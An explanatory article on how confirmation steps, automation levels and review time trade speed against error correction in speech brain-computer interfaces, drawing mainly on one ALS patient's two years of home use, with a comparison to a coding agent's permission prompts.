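# User control, automation speed and the chance to correct errors in AI-mediated interfaces

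## What happens between a person's intention and the system's output

In an AI-mediated interface, a model interprets, completes or carries out what a person intends. Examples include keyboards that finish words, dictation programs and assistants that send email on someone's behalf. The person supplies part of the output and the model supplies the rest. This saves effort, but it also means the system can, in the user's name, produce text the user never meant or take an action the user never requested.

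Designers can make an AI-mediated interface wait for the user's approval before an output takes effect, which protects the user but slows everything down. If they let the system run on instead, the user has fewer chances to notice and stop a mistake. This trade-off is especially clear in speech brain-computer interfaces (speech BCIs) and software agents. A speech BCI uses brain activity to decode the speech that a paralysed person attempts or imagines, and turns it into text or a synthetic voice. A software agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or running commands, and may ask permission before it acts. The two have little in common technically, but both act on a model's guess about what the person wants.

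### One sentence through a speech BCI

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man, referred to as T15, who has used a speech BCI at home for most of two years. He has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively paralyses the muscles, and can no longer speak intelligibly. The part of his brain that drives his speech muscles is still active when he tries to speak, and surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in it.

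One of the sentences he put through the system was "can you turn on the air conditioning i am getting hot". He attempts to say it, usually by moving his face without making a sound. Software that runs continuously detects the attempt, so he doesn't need to press a start button. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses the recorded activity to assign probabilities to 41 options: the 39 phonemes (speech sounds) of American English, silence, and a blank symbol that the training method requires. The network outputs only probabilities, so it might give one vowel 60% and a neighbouring vowel 30%. A language model then searches a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words for the sequence that fits both these probabilities and the usual patterns of English. Words appear on a screen while he is still going. Once he stops, the system makes a slower second pass in which it recomputes the phonemes, assembles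 candidate sentences, and uses a large language model to rank them.

The language model adds information that T15 did not specify. If the signal leaves "hot" and "hat" about equally likely, the model correctly chooses "hot" because it fits better after "i am getting". But when the decoder has misread several sounds, the same preference for likely English can produce a wrong sentence that still reads smoothly. T15 marked "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as only mostly correct, and a stranger cannot tell which words are wrong. Other errors are obvious, such as a request for access to "the premium waters for the anna doll".

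*The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* (van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues, 2024), a review of the ethics literature, notes that people often begin a sentence without knowing how it will end. Their intention may therefore not be definite enough to compare with the output. Language models "fill in the gaps", which makes it hard for users and developers to judge whether the output carries the intended meaning. The review describes the result as shared control between the user and the system.

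When the final text is on the screen, T15 can correct it, and he rates its accuracy. He can then have the system type it into a program on his computer or read it aloud in a synthetic voice trained to resemble his voice from before the illness. He does all this mainly by resting his gaze on a button for half a second to one second.

The *commit point* is the moment an output takes effect. For this sentence, that is when the voice speaks or the text appears in the other program. A *confirmation step* is a point before then at which the system waits for the user's approval, and choosing playback serves as one here. But anyone sitting beside T15 who can see the screen reads the words as they form, and for that person the sentence takes effect before T15 has approved it.

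### One request through a coding agent

Anthropic documents the equivalent sequence for its coding agent, Claude Code. A developer might type, "Tidy up the project and get the tests passing again." The agent can start in plan mode, where it reads files, runs commands to explore, and writes a plan. In this mode, it ordinarily cannot edit the source code until the developer approves. The plan might propose removing temporary files, updating an old library and repairing two functions. The developer can accept the plan, send it back with comments, or rewrite it in a text editor.

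The model has already added a good deal to the request to "tidy up", which did not mention a library. The more consequential additions come when the agent turns the plan into commands. "Remove temporary files" may become a command to delete a folder called "scratch", where the developer keeps notes that exist nowhere else. The developer had approved only the plan's description of this step, which was harmless.

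If the developer has chosen to review actions one at a time, which Anthropic calls Manual mode, Claude Code shows the proposed command and waits for confirmation before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. This *permission prompt* covers one specific action, and it is the first place where "scratch" appears next to the word for delete. The commit point comes when the command runs, so a single request can have dozens of commit points, whereas a spoken sentence has one.

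In current versions, interactive sessions start by default in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in place of the developer and most prompts no longer appear. Developers now have to select manual mode, which used to be the usual starting point.

### Stepping in, and putting right

The *intervention window* is the time between when an error can first be noticed and when it can no longer be prevented. For T15, it opens when a wrong word appears on the screen or, if the second pass introduced the mistake, when the final text replaces the provisional one. It closes at playback. The system waits for him, so he can technically take as long as he likes, though the person he is talking to may have moved on to another subject. For the developer in Manual mode, the window opens with the prompt and closes with a keystroke. Without the prompt, it lasts only from the command's appearance to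 its execution, and a developer who is looking at something else has no chance to intervene.

*Correctability* is the broader term for how far people can notice an error, stop it before the commit point, or repair it afterwards. How much they can repair varies greatly, even within one system. T15 can follow a wrong sentence with a right one, but the listener has heard both. A developer can usually undo an edit to a file because programmers keep their work under version control, which stores earlier states, but the deleted notes are lost if nobody ever added them to version control.

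Anthropic recommends one Claude Code mode to people who want to review edits afterwards, and it shows how easily these cases get mixed. In that mode, the agent can edit files in the working folder and run common file commands there, including deletion, without asking. Later review works well for edits that version control has recorded, but it helps much less when a folder has been deleted.

### How to measure speed and error

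English speakers converse at about 150 words per minute, the usual benchmark for communication speed. T15 averaged 56 with the BCI, a little over a third of that rate. His other means of communication were much slower. He averaged 6.8 words per minute through people who had learned to interpret his speech, and 6.3 when he typed with a head-controlled mouse.

The standard measure of error is the word error rate. Card and colleagues calculate it by counting the changes that would turn the decoded text into the intended text:

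word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ number of words intended

If someone means "do not call him today" and the system outputs "do call him today", one of five words is missing and the word error rate is 20%. The rate is also 20% if the output is "do not phone him today", which keeps the meaning. Because the measure does not account for the consequences of errors, a low rate does not by itself show that the remaining errors are harmless. The measure also requires a known correct text, which researchers obtain by asking the participant to repeat sentences from a screen. Free conversation has no such text, so Card and colleagues relied on T15's own ratings, which he gave strictly, down to the difference between "cat" and "cats".

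A speech BCI's speed should be read together with its error rate. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues cite two speech BCIs, one that had reached 78 words per minute with a word error rate of 25% and another that had reached 62 words per minute with a rate of 23.8%. At those error rates, a sentence as long as T15's request about the air conditioning would contain two or three wrong words on average.

*Latency* is the delay between an input and the output it produces. In T15's system, words appear on the screen about 160 to 240 milliseconds after he attempts them, which is fast enough to follow along. The final text has a longer latency. With the newer of the study's two decoders, it appeared a median of 1.2 seconds after he finished a sentence of under 20 words, and 5.2 seconds after a longer one. He cannot properly check a sentence until then, because the second pass may still change it.

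Together, these delays help determine the *effective communication rate*, the number of words conveyed per minute including time for review and correction. A 20-word sentence spoken at 60 words per minute takes 20 seconds. If the final text takes another two seconds to appear and the user spends eight seconds reading and approving it, the total is 30 seconds and the effective rate is 40 words per minute.

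Coding agents have no natural equivalent of words per minute. The time lost to confirmation is the time a person spends on prompts and the time the agent sits idle. For errors, the useful measure is the *detection rate*, the share of harmful outputs that a human or automated reviewer stops.

### The ten levels of automation

Engineers faced the same choice with remotely operated machines long before language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed a scale of levels from full human control to full automation. Sheridan later wrote, in O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the scale was a response to the popular belief that a system is either automated or not. The US Federal Aviation Administration adopted a version of the scale in its design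 standard. The wording below follows the FAA's *Chapter 3 Automation* (2003), with numbers added from the bottom up.

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative |
| 5 | Acts if the user approves |
| 6 | Allows the user a limited time to veto, then acts |
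| 7 | Acts, then informs the user |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the user only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the user only if the system's own criteria call for it |
| 10 | Acts autonomously, without human intervention |

At both level 5 and level 6, the computer chooses the action, and the user can see it in advance and prevent it. The difference is that if the user does nothing, the action goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5.

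Suppose a speech BCI produces 100 sentences and five are wrong. At level 5, if each approval takes three seconds, the user spends 300 seconds on confirmation, 285 of them on correct sentences. At level 6, a one-second countdown to playback replaces the approval. The total delay falls to 100 seconds, and the user doesn't have to do anything for the 95 correct sentences. For the five wrong ones, however, the user has only one second to read the text, recognise the error and operate the veto, and T15's buttons alone need half a second to a second of steady gaze. The countdown sets both the delay and the time available to object, so making it long enough for a usable veto would also make the user wait longer after every sentence, right or wrong.

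If T15's eye tracker loses its calibration, a level 5 system leaves him silent, while a level 6 system speaks sentences he cannot stop. Which failure is worse depends on the sentence, because a call for help should probably go out anyway, but consent to a medical procedure should not.

The FAA chapter recommends that automation only suggest a preferred action when a task involves greater uncertainty and risk. This is level 4, one level below the permission prompt. A developer could follow the rule by reading the proposed command and typing it in person, but T15 could not, because carrying out the action himself would mean speaking. For someone who depends on the interface to act at all, level 5, the permission prompt, is in practice the most cautious level at which the system can speak for them.

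The scale has limits as a guide to design, and Sheridan's later account grants that it was never intended as one. A single number seldom describes a whole system. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) more usefully asked which functions of a system designers should automate, and how far. T15's interface, for example, chooses words without his approval but speaks them only when he asks. Claude Code's auto mode also fits the scale badly, because the scale covers one human and one computer, and auto mode adds a second model that can block the first. The scale also suggests that each increase in automation must reduce the user's control. That is true of the step from level 5 to level 6 if everything else stays fixed, but a better display or a quicker veto might change the trade-off.

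A system that waits for approval delays the user every time, even when its output is right. Skipping approval avoids the delay, but a wrong output may then take effect before the user has had a real chance to stop it.

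## Three kinds of control: starting, steering and stopping

A person can have a lot of one kind of control and very little of another, but Sheridan and Verplank's scale treats control as a single quantity. For example, someone might decide exactly when a device speaks but have little influence over its words. Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, distinguish three kinds of control over a speech BCI, using terms from earlier philosophical work on how people act through such interfaces.

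*Executory control* is control over whether the system starts producing an output, and which output it starts. In ordinary action the two go together, because people can only start a specific action, such as raising an arm or saying hello. A BCI can separate them, so that the user's signal to begin works every time but the device starts on the wrong sentence. Executory control also fails when the device begins without a command, for instance because a private thought produced brain activity similar to that of intended speech.

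*Guidance control* is control over an output while the system is producing it. It is limited even in a healthy body. People who raise an arm are unaware of most of the muscles involved, but they can see or feel the arm drifting and correct it. With a speech BCI, guidance control would mean being able to change a phrase as it forms.

A *veto* is a command that stops an output already under way. Philosophers disagree about whether it differs from guidance, because stopping your hand short of a hot stove is arguably a way of guiding it. Maslen and Rainey think the distinction is worth making when a machine runs much of the process, because the user may then be able to stop something they cannot redirect. Suppose a patient means "I want the operation postponed" but sees that the device is about to say "cancelled". Guidance would let the patient replace that word. If the patient can only stop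 the device before it says the word, the listener hears "I want the operation", which has a meaning of its own.

T15 has executory control when his attempt to speak starts the decoding and again when he presses the button for playback. He steers mainly through the attempt itself, since the words on the screen follow the sounds he tries to make, and he can correct the text afterwards. For a coding agent, the developer's request is the executory command, comments on the plan are coarse guidance, and interrupting the run is a veto.

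Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues point out that reviewing a finished sentence before it goes out is a form of executory control, because the user decides only whether the device will say it. This kind of confirmation step is easy to mistake for steering, but a system can ask for approval at every step and still give its user very little guidance control.

### Why speech is harder to hand over than movement

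Maslen and Rainey argue that guidance control matters more in a speech BCI than in one that moves a wheelchair or a robotic arm. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When people speak freely, their intentions are often "hazy". They know that they want to agree, or to dispute a point, but have not yet chosen the words.
2. A speaker therefore cannot usually give the device a finished goal to carry out, because the content becomes definite only as the words form.
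3. Speakers care how they say something, as well as what they achieve by saying it.
4. The user of a speech BCI therefore needs to influence the words as they form, and designers may have to give up some of the efficiency of automation to allow this.

The main contrast is with a brain-controlled wheelchair. Its user chooses among four commands (forward, stop, left or right) by performing a different mental task for each. Each task produces a recognisable pattern in an EEG, a recording of electrical activity from the scalp. The chair's controller combines the command with information about its surroundings, such as a wall on the left, to avoid obstacles and smooth out turns without further instruction. Someone crossing a room knows where they want to end up and can tell whether they have arrived, so they may be glad to leave the exact path to the machine. Maslen and Rainey suggest that giving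 up guidance can increase this person's autonomy overall, because they reach the places they choose with less effort.

The difference between movement and speech is one of degree. A wheelchair user may want to pass the window or stay well away from a particular relative, and Maslen and Rainey accept that movement is not always just a means to an end. Some speech, meanwhile, has a clear goal. When T15 asked someone to turn on the air conditioning, almost any polite wording would have done. The idea of hazy intentions fits an argument or a condolence much better than a request like this, so the case for guidance is stronger for some uses of a speech BCI than for others.

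The inference from hazy intentions to being unable to choose a goal is also weaker than it looks. A person who could not have composed a sentence in advance may still recognise it as the right one when a screen offers it. Maslen and Rainey show that speakers often cannot *command* a sentence beforehand, but they may still be able to choose from candidates. The candidates may influence that choice, though, since someone with only a rough idea of what they want to say can easily settle for the first suggestion that comes close.

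Millions of people let their phones suggest or correct words without any great loss of control. Maslen and Rainey argue that this predictive texting has protections that a speech BCI might lack. The words are visible as they appear, the texter usually chooses whether to accept the next suggestion, and nothing reaches the other person until the texter presses send. Pressing send is a second go-signal, separate from composing the message.

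The device they had in mind in 2020 would have spoken continuously, with no draft stage. T15's interface is closer to the phone, since he sees text first and starts the voice separately. A draft reduces the need to steer each word as it forms, but it adds a wait before every sentence. The original concern still applies fully to any system that speaks while the user is forming the sentence.

Continuous speech can also make it harder to tell which words came from the model, because people often work out what they think by hearing themselves talk. A texter can compare the word on the screen with the word they had in mind, but someone who hears a synthetic voice complete a half-formed thought may be unable to separate the model's part from their own. Maslen and Rainey note that the user may experience the whole sentence as their own.

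Speakers may care about how they say things and still prefer speed to control. In the editorial *The ethics of speech ownership in the context of neural control*, Freudenburg, Berezutskaya and Herbert (2024) distinguish between using a speech BCI as an instrument, for instance to tell a carer what one needs, and using it to express opinions and emotions. They suggest that accuracy and transparency may come first in instrumental use, while speed and fluency may matter more in expressive use. Maslen and Rainey also start from the expressive character of speech, but conclude that designers should be willing to give up efficiency. Both views are plausible, because a joke can fail if the wording is wrong or if it arrives ten seconds late. The people who use these devices should judge which loss is worse, and van Stuijvenberg and colleagues accordingly call for studies of what users prefer.

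### Accuracy, ownership and responsibility

Control over a speech BCI depends on its accuracy, which can mean two things. Maslen and Rainey call a device *technically accurate* if it carries information faithfully at every stage. The electrodes must pick up the right activity, the software must represent it correctly and map it to movements of the mouth and throat, and the synthetic sound must match those movements. *Semantic accuracy* is the match between what the user wanted to say and what the output means.

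A device can be technically accurate and still get the meaning wrong because of what the language model adds. Semantic accuracy is also much harder to check when the user's intention is unclear. Card and colleagues calculated word error rates from copied sentences, where the intention is always clear, so the rates don't measure how well the device conveys meaning in free conversation.

*Ownership* concerns the user's relationship to the words after they are expressed. According to Maslen and Rainey, a user owns an utterance if they would endorse it on reflection, knowing that the device had influenced it. The endorsement must either fit the user's character (the values, desires and beliefs they have held over time) or rest on other reasons the user could give. Ownership differs from the feeling of having acted. For example, a person may feel oddly detached from a robotic arm that did exactly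 what they wanted.

*Responsibility* depends on how much control the user had and what they could have foreseen. A user who knows that the device sometimes goes wrong may be responsible for producing a harmful sentence even if they did not choose its content.

In a hypothetical case, a woman uses a BCI that decodes imagined speech. While her sister is visiting, the thought "I wish she would go home" crosses her mind, and the device says it aloud, word for word. Technically, the device has worked perfectly. Maslen and Rainey would also count the sentence as semantically accurate, because they allow that a device can accurately voice an intrusive thought. (This is in tension with their own definition, because the woman did not want to say anything.) She does not own the sentence if, on reflection, she rejects it as a passing irritation. If she knew that the device sometimes voiced stray thoughts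 and left it running, she may still bear some responsibility for the fact that it spoke. On Maslen and Rainey's view, though, she would not deserve blame for the content.

If she really does want her sister to leave, the sentence represents her truthfully, although she never chose to say it. *Neuroprosthetic Speech*, by Rainey, Maslen and colleagues, describes such speech as authentic but involuntary. It also describes the reverse, in which a user speaks voluntarily but the device distorts the message.

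Ownership does not require semantic accuracy either. People sometimes tell a friend, "You took the words out of my mouth," and a BCI user might feel the same about a phrase the model supplied. Maslen and Rainey think this is especially likely when the model has learned from what the user has said and endorsed. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues describe a study in which potential users wanted a personalised model so that they could talk to people close to them in familiar ways, but they worried that it might reveal too much about the users themselves.

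Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues identify a weakness in a standard based on the user's own endorsement. A user might hear a sentence that was not quite what they meant and decide on reflection that they do stand by it, in which case the model has helped to form the view they endorse. Maslen and Rainey partly guard against this by asking whether the user would endorse the words *knowing* how the device works. However, a user who cannot tell which words the model added has little basis for reflecting on them.

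Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu (2020) argue in *When Thinking is Doing* that actions performed through a BCI should generally count as ordinary actions. They would widen the legal definition of an action, which currently refers to a "willed bodily movement". Maslen and Rainey add that users can be responsible for an action that does not feel like their own, provided they knowingly controlled the device. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues see a remaining gap in responsibility, because the model's contribution may reduce the user's responsibility for a sentence, but the device cannot be blamed instead.

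### Whether a language model reduces control or adds to it

The concern about guidance is largely about language models, because they change the output in ways the user does not direct. Sankaran, Moses and colleagues (2023), some of whom build speech BCIs, offer the most direct reply in *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*. They argue that decoding from brain activity alone still produces many errors, so a user without a language model would often fail to get their message across at all. If the model brings the output closer to what the user meant, it increases their ability to act on their intentions.

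The reply is easier to assess with a simplified version of how such decoders choose between sentences:

score = log P(signal | sentence) + λ × log P(sentence)

The first term measures how well the recorded brain activity fits a candidate sentence. The second measures how likely the sentence is in ordinary English, and λ sets the language model's weight. The decoder outputs the sentence with the highest score.

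Suppose a user wants to say "this is grave news", and the only serious alternative is "this is great news". The two differ by a single consonant. The signal favours "grave" by 60 to 40, but the language model gives "great" nine times the probability of "grave". With λ set to 1, "great" wins by 6 to 1 and the user announces the opposite of what they meant. If a clearer signal had favoured "grave" by 99 to 1, "grave" would have won by 11 to 1 despite the language model.

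The language model causes the error in this example, but it would correct far more errors than it caused if the user mostly said ordinary things, so Sankaran and colleagues are probably right about the average. However, the remaining errors will tend to fall on unusual sentences, where control over the wording may matter most. A clearer signal reduces this problem because the decoder then relies less on what people typically say.

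Sankaran and colleagues compare this use of a language model to autocorrect. They include in this category systems that revise a sentence after decoding, and systems that generate possible continuations and then check which one best fits the brain activity that follows. In the second kind, the model proposes the words, but the user's brain activity still helps to choose between them. Sankaran and colleagues contrast both kinds with autocomplete, where the model produces words ahead of the user to save time. They accept that autocomplete involves a trade-off between efficiency and control, and they want each user to be able to set the balance. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues recommend adjustable settings, including the weight of the language model (λ in the formula).

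This considerably narrows the disagreement with Maslen and Rainey. Both sides can accept a model that helps recover words the user is trying to say, and both see a drawback when it supplies words the user has not yet attempted. The boundary is less clear in practice, because when the signal for part of a sentence is very weak, the decoder has to fill that part in from context, and autocorrect then does much the same job as autocomplete.

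Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues identify a further problem with building guidance control into a device. Checking a sentence once it is complete is too coarse for steering. The user would need to review the output continuously and adjust it while speaking. That would require even faster decoding, which would probably have to rely more on predictive algorithms. The model would then have more influence over the words, which the review was supposed to limit.

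They support this puzzle with a quotation from Maslen and Rainey that does not quite fit. In the review, the quoted sentence appears to recommend automating "correction and retraction", but van Stuijvenberg and colleagues inserted those words. Maslen and Rainey are discussing the veto, and they mean that it becomes more valuable as more of the *speech production* is automatic. The puzzle still needs an answer because it does not depend on the quotation.

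The puzzle's weakest premise is that faster decoding needs more prediction. In T15's system, the provisional words appear almost at once and rely less on language models than the final text does, but they may contain errors that the slower second pass would have removed. Designers who want fast output can accept more errors, rely more on prediction, or obtain a better signal from the brain. Sankaran and colleagues expect improvements from better implants, computational methods and understanding of how the brain produces speech. To the extent that these improvements arrive, continuous steering would not have to defeat itself. Until then, the puzzle describes a real constraint. Sankaran and colleagues add that when the voice follows the user's attempts almost immediately, any correction has to compete with the next words.

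Practice may also give users some ability to steer the device. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues suggest that people could learn to stress certain sounds, or to choose words that the device decodes reliably. This would help them get a message across, but Freudenburg and colleagues mention that if a user picks a word because the device can handle it, its ordinary meaning may not match what the user wanted to convey.

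### How the device knows when to start

Executory control is easier to design for than guidance because the device only needs to recognise whether the user wants to speak. Sankaran and colleagues recommend a separate module that detects when intended speech begins and ends, before the device decodes its content. They cite one system that recognised voice-related brain activity with 92% accuracy and another that detected 98% of attempts to say a word.

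They also suggest a separate control signal that is unlikely to be confused with speech. An attempted hand movement works well, since researchers have decoded such movements from the same implant that decodes speech. People who retain some movement could use their eyes or a foot. The user could then switch decoding on and off, open a menu, or confirm an important message. The off switch matters because nobody can physically switch off the implant. The signal has to suit the individual, and van Stuijvenberg and colleagues warn that some users may lose the ability to produce a given signal reliably.

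The need for a start signal depends on how easily private thoughts could trigger the device. Sankaran and colleagues considered this unlikely for BCIs that record from regions involved in movement or sensation, where they did not expect to find private inner speech. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested this with four participants, including T15, and found a greater risk than Sankaran and colleagues had expected.

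Kunz and colleagues found that imagined words produced patterns in the motor cortex similar to, but weaker than, those of attempted words. Three participants used a brain-computer interface that decoded sentences they only imagined saying. With a vocabulary of 50 words, their word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. With 125,000 words, two of them had error rates between 26% and 54%. The three participants preferred imagining speech to attempting it because it took less physical effort and looked more natural. But a decoder trained only on attempted speech could also decode some imagined speech, so even a user who never chose an inner-speech device might be at risk of unintended output.

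Kunz and colleagues tested whether thoughts could leak when nobody had asked for inner speech by giving T15 and another participant, T16, a counting task. Each looked at a grid of 100 coloured shapes and silently counted those of one shape and colour. The researchers decoded the brain activity with a decoder that could output only number words and chose each one independently of the others. The decoded numbers tended to rise as the participant counted, which suggests that the device was picking up the count. When participants thought freely in response to prompts such as a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish, and the researchers could not recover complete, intelligible sentences.

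Listening may also cause false starts, because hearing speech activates some of the same brain regions as producing it. In a test with seven words, Kunz and colleagues identified the word T16 was hearing 92% of the time, compared with 80% for words she was trying to say aloud. A device that cannot distinguish hearing from attempted speech might respond to what someone else says.

For BCIs that decode attempted speech, the researchers found a difference in brain activity between attempted and imagined speech. They averaged the activity for all seven words when participants attempted them, did the same for imagined words, and called the direction from one average to the other the "motor-intent" dimension. When they removed this dimension from the data, a classifier still identified the words about as well, but it became much worse at telling attempted speech from imagined speech. They then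 trained a decoder on both kinds of speech, with all the imagined sentences labelled as silence. The decoder learned to ignore imagined speech while decoding attempted speech about as well as before. They tested this only on recorded data, so they don't yet know how well it works in live use.

That solution doesn't help someone who wants to communicate through imagined speech. Kunz and colleagues instead used a keyword that the user imagines saying before a sentence, much as people say "Alexa" to wake a smart speaker. The device suppresses all output until it detects the keyword. The keyword they chose, "chittychittybangbang", is phonetically complex and unlikely to come up by accident.

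One participant, T12, tested the keyword in real time. She saw each of 40 sentences twice, once with a symbol that meant she should imagine the keyword first and once without the symbol. A trial counted as a success if the device produced output after the keyword, or produced none when there was no keyword. The device succeeded in 79 of the 80 trials (98.75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 93% to almost 100%).

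The result is encouraging, but the test was easier than daily life in some respects. Only 40 trials tested whether the device would stay locked, and even a perfect record on 40 trials would be compatible with a false-start rate of up to about 7%. In those trials T12 imagined sentences from the screen, so the test did not cover her spontaneous thoughts. The researchers also set the language model to treat sentences with and without the keyword as equally likely, which matched the test. At home, a person probably thinks many sentences for each one they want to say aloud, so the same setting would make false starts more likely.

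Once T12 had unlocked the device, its word error rate was 43%, even with a vocabulary of only 50 words plus the keyword. She had almost perfect control over whether the device produced a sentence, but much less over which sentence it produced.

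## How confirmation slows communication

The user of a speech BCI that sometimes gets words wrong has to check its output. T15 must approve each sentence before playback, a form of executory control that takes time even when the text is right.

### Calculating the effective rate

To calculate the effective communication rate, suppose a user's sentences average *n* words and the system decodes *r* words per minute, so that a sentence takes *n/r* minutes to say. The user then spends *c* minutes reviewing it. In a fraction *q* of cases the user also corrects it, which takes *k* minutes, so corrections add an average of *qk* minutes to each sentence. Dividing the number of words by the total time gives the effective rate, *R*:

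R = n / (n/r + c + qk)

During T15's personal use of the BCI, Card and colleagues recorded 183,060 sentences containing 1,960,163 words, or about 10.7 words per sentence. At his average of 56 words per minute, a sentence of that length takes 11.5 seconds to say. The table shows how his rate would fall if he spent more time on each sentence after saying it. The rates are illustrative because Card and colleagues do not report how long he takes to read and approve a sentence. The last row uses two figures from his use of the correction screens, described below.

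| After each sentence, the user | Average time added | Effective rate (words per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Moves straight on | 0 seconds | 56 |
| Reviews it for 3 seconds | 3 seconds | 44 |
| Waits for 6 seconds | 6 seconds | 37 |
| Reviews it for 3 seconds, and spends 62 seconds correcting 12.9% of sentences | 11 seconds | 29 |

*Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a review of research on implanted BCIs, gives the speed of typing on a smartphone as 36 words per minute. A six-second wait after each sentence would therefore slow T15 to about the speed of someone texting.

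Faster decoding has a limited benefit because it shortens only the time spent speaking. If a BCI decoded speech at 150 words per minute, the rate of ordinary conversation, a three-second review of each 10.7-word sentence would reduce the effective rate to 88 words per minute. With the 11 seconds of checking and correcting per sentence in the last row, the rate could not exceed 58 words per minute even if decoding were instant.

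Users can reduce the review time per word by saying more before each check. With a three-second review, a 40-word utterance at 56 words per minute has an effective rate of 52 words per minute, compared with 44 for a sentence of average length. T15 often strings several sentences together, and the longest utterance the system decoded without a mistake had 215 words. But longer utterances are more likely to contain an error. If each word independently has a 95% chance of being correct, 10 words are all correct about 60% of the time, and 40 words only 13% of the time. The slower second pass also takes longer on long utterances, which offsets some of the time saved.

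All of this assumes that the published figure of 56 words per minute leaves out review time. Card and colleagues do not define how they calculated it, but it probably does, because they describe it as a speaking speed when they discuss how it changed over time. If the figure included everything, the 11.5 seconds per sentence would also have to cover the one to two seconds that the system needs to produce the final text of a short sentence and at least one button selection by gaze. T15 would then have been speaking at between 65 and 77 words per minute, yet he averaged only 49.7 when the researchers asked him to repeat sentences from a screen using the same silent technique. This comparison is not conclusive, because people may speak faster when they choose their own words, but 56 words per minute is best read as an upper limit on how fast he communicates with someone who waits for the approved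 sentence.

### What happens after T15 stops speaking

*A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026) describes the screens T15 uses and how the researchers developed them with him over 22 months. When he has finished speaking, he either selects a "Done" button or waits six seconds, after which the system treats the utterance as finished. The system cannot reliably distinguish a finished utterance from a pause to think about the next word, so the timeout is long to reduce the chance of cutting him off, not to give him time for review.

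The wait still counts towards the total. If T15 selects "Done", the selection takes half a second to a second, the final text of a short sentence arrives a little over a second later with the newer decoder, and rating it requires another selection. Together these steps take two to three seconds, not counting reading time, so the three-second review in the table is close to a minimum. If he lets the timer run out instead, the total is about eight seconds and his effective rate falls to about 33 words per minute. Most of that delay comes from the system establishing that he has stopped talking, so a quicker approval button would do little to reduce it.

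The rating screen offers four choices: "correct", "one word wrong", "mostly correct" and "incorrect". It also has a button that opens the correction screens. Playback and typing come after the rating. The menu includes switches labelled "auto play" and "auto type". Their names suggest that they start playback and typing without a separate command, which would remove that confirmation step. Peracha and colleagues do not report how often the user uses them.

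Peracha and colleagues note that the rating also shows other people in the room how accurate the sentence is. If T15 marks a sentence "mostly correct", his listeners know to allow for a wrong word. The rating takes him about a second, while correcting the sentence would take a minute. His listeners have to work out which word is wrong, but they can often do so from context, or ask.

The researchers also added features that make waiting easier on both sides. The screen shows recent sentences so that people talking to T15 can keep track of the subject, and he can use a horn button to get someone's attention. The horn is much faster than a sentence because there is nothing to decode or check.

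In a conversation, a delay also affects who gets to speak, even if the average rate looks respectable. In Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, Daniel Rubin, a neurologist who works on BCIs, says speed matters for being part of a conversation. T15, who has allowed the researchers to use his name, Casey Harrell, makes the same point from experience in *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, written with the device's lead researcher, Card. Before the implant, he writes, keeping up with a conversation was "out of the question", but now he is part of it. He adds that he can do everything an ordinary computer user does, "just slower".

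He can therefore tolerate the delays, but he would still like them gone. One of the three improvements he most wants is a decoder that turns brain activity directly into a voice in real time, without text in between. Such streaming voice synthesis would remove the wait, but it would also remove the draft he now checks.

### Nearly two years at home

For the first nine months after the operation, T15 could use the BCI only when a researcher was there to set it up, usually two to four times a week. From day 281, his care partners could connect the equipment themselves. His average use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours per day, and he used the system on 364 of the next 397 days. Setup took about 20 minutes, after which he could use it for up to 19 hours without further help. Card and colleagues recorded more than 3,800 hours of use by the end of the study period.

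He spent only a small part of that time speaking. At 56 words per minute, nearly two million words take about 580 hours. Reviewing every sentence for three seconds would have added about 150 hours.

T15's ratings show what the checking turned up:

| Outcome | Share of 183,060 sentences |
|---|---|
| Correct at once | 53.3% |
| Correct after he edited it | 12.9% |
| Left as "mostly correct" | 26.1% |
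| Left as "incorrect" | about 7.7% |

Card and colleagues report that T15 labelled 92% of sentences as at least mostly correct, which is the sum of the first three rows. The share of sentences with any error is more informative about the value of a confirmation step. Almost half of the sentences contained something he had not meant to say, and a system that spoke each sentence as soon as it was ready would have spoken these too.

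However, T15 left about a third of his sentences with errors he knew about. He told Card and colleagues that he calls a sentence "mostly correct" if at least two thirds of its words are right, though most such sentences of more than ten words are between 85% and 95% correct. An error of that size may not matter in conversation. Peracha and colleagues point out that the listener can usually still follow, whereas T15 may want every word to be right in a report or an email. For about a quarter of his sentences, then, T15 could have made a correction at the confirmation step but decided that it wasn't worth the time.

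The "incorrect" sentences may make the decoder look less accurate than it is in ordinary conversation. T15 believes that most of them come from what he calls his "obsession" with getting the exact right word, which makes him try the same difficult word repeatedly. He also finds that the decoder does worse on utterances of three words or fewer, because they give it little context. These short utterances are the ones that a fixed review time already slows the most. At 56 words per minute, a three-word reply takes 3.2 seconds to say, so a three-second review nearly halves its rate.

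Confirmation also kept the system from speaking outputs that were not attempts to speak. Card and colleagues found that the decoder occasionally detected speech while T15 was asleep and produced nonsense. They classed him as tired or asleep when the eye tracker had recorded nothing for at least two minutes, and counted 3,714 outputs in this state, compared with 139,364 when he was alert. They acknowledge that this method is crude because it infers his state from missing eye-tracking data. As long as playback needed a separate command, outputs produced while he was asleep stayed on the screen, because he could not rest his gaze on the playback button.

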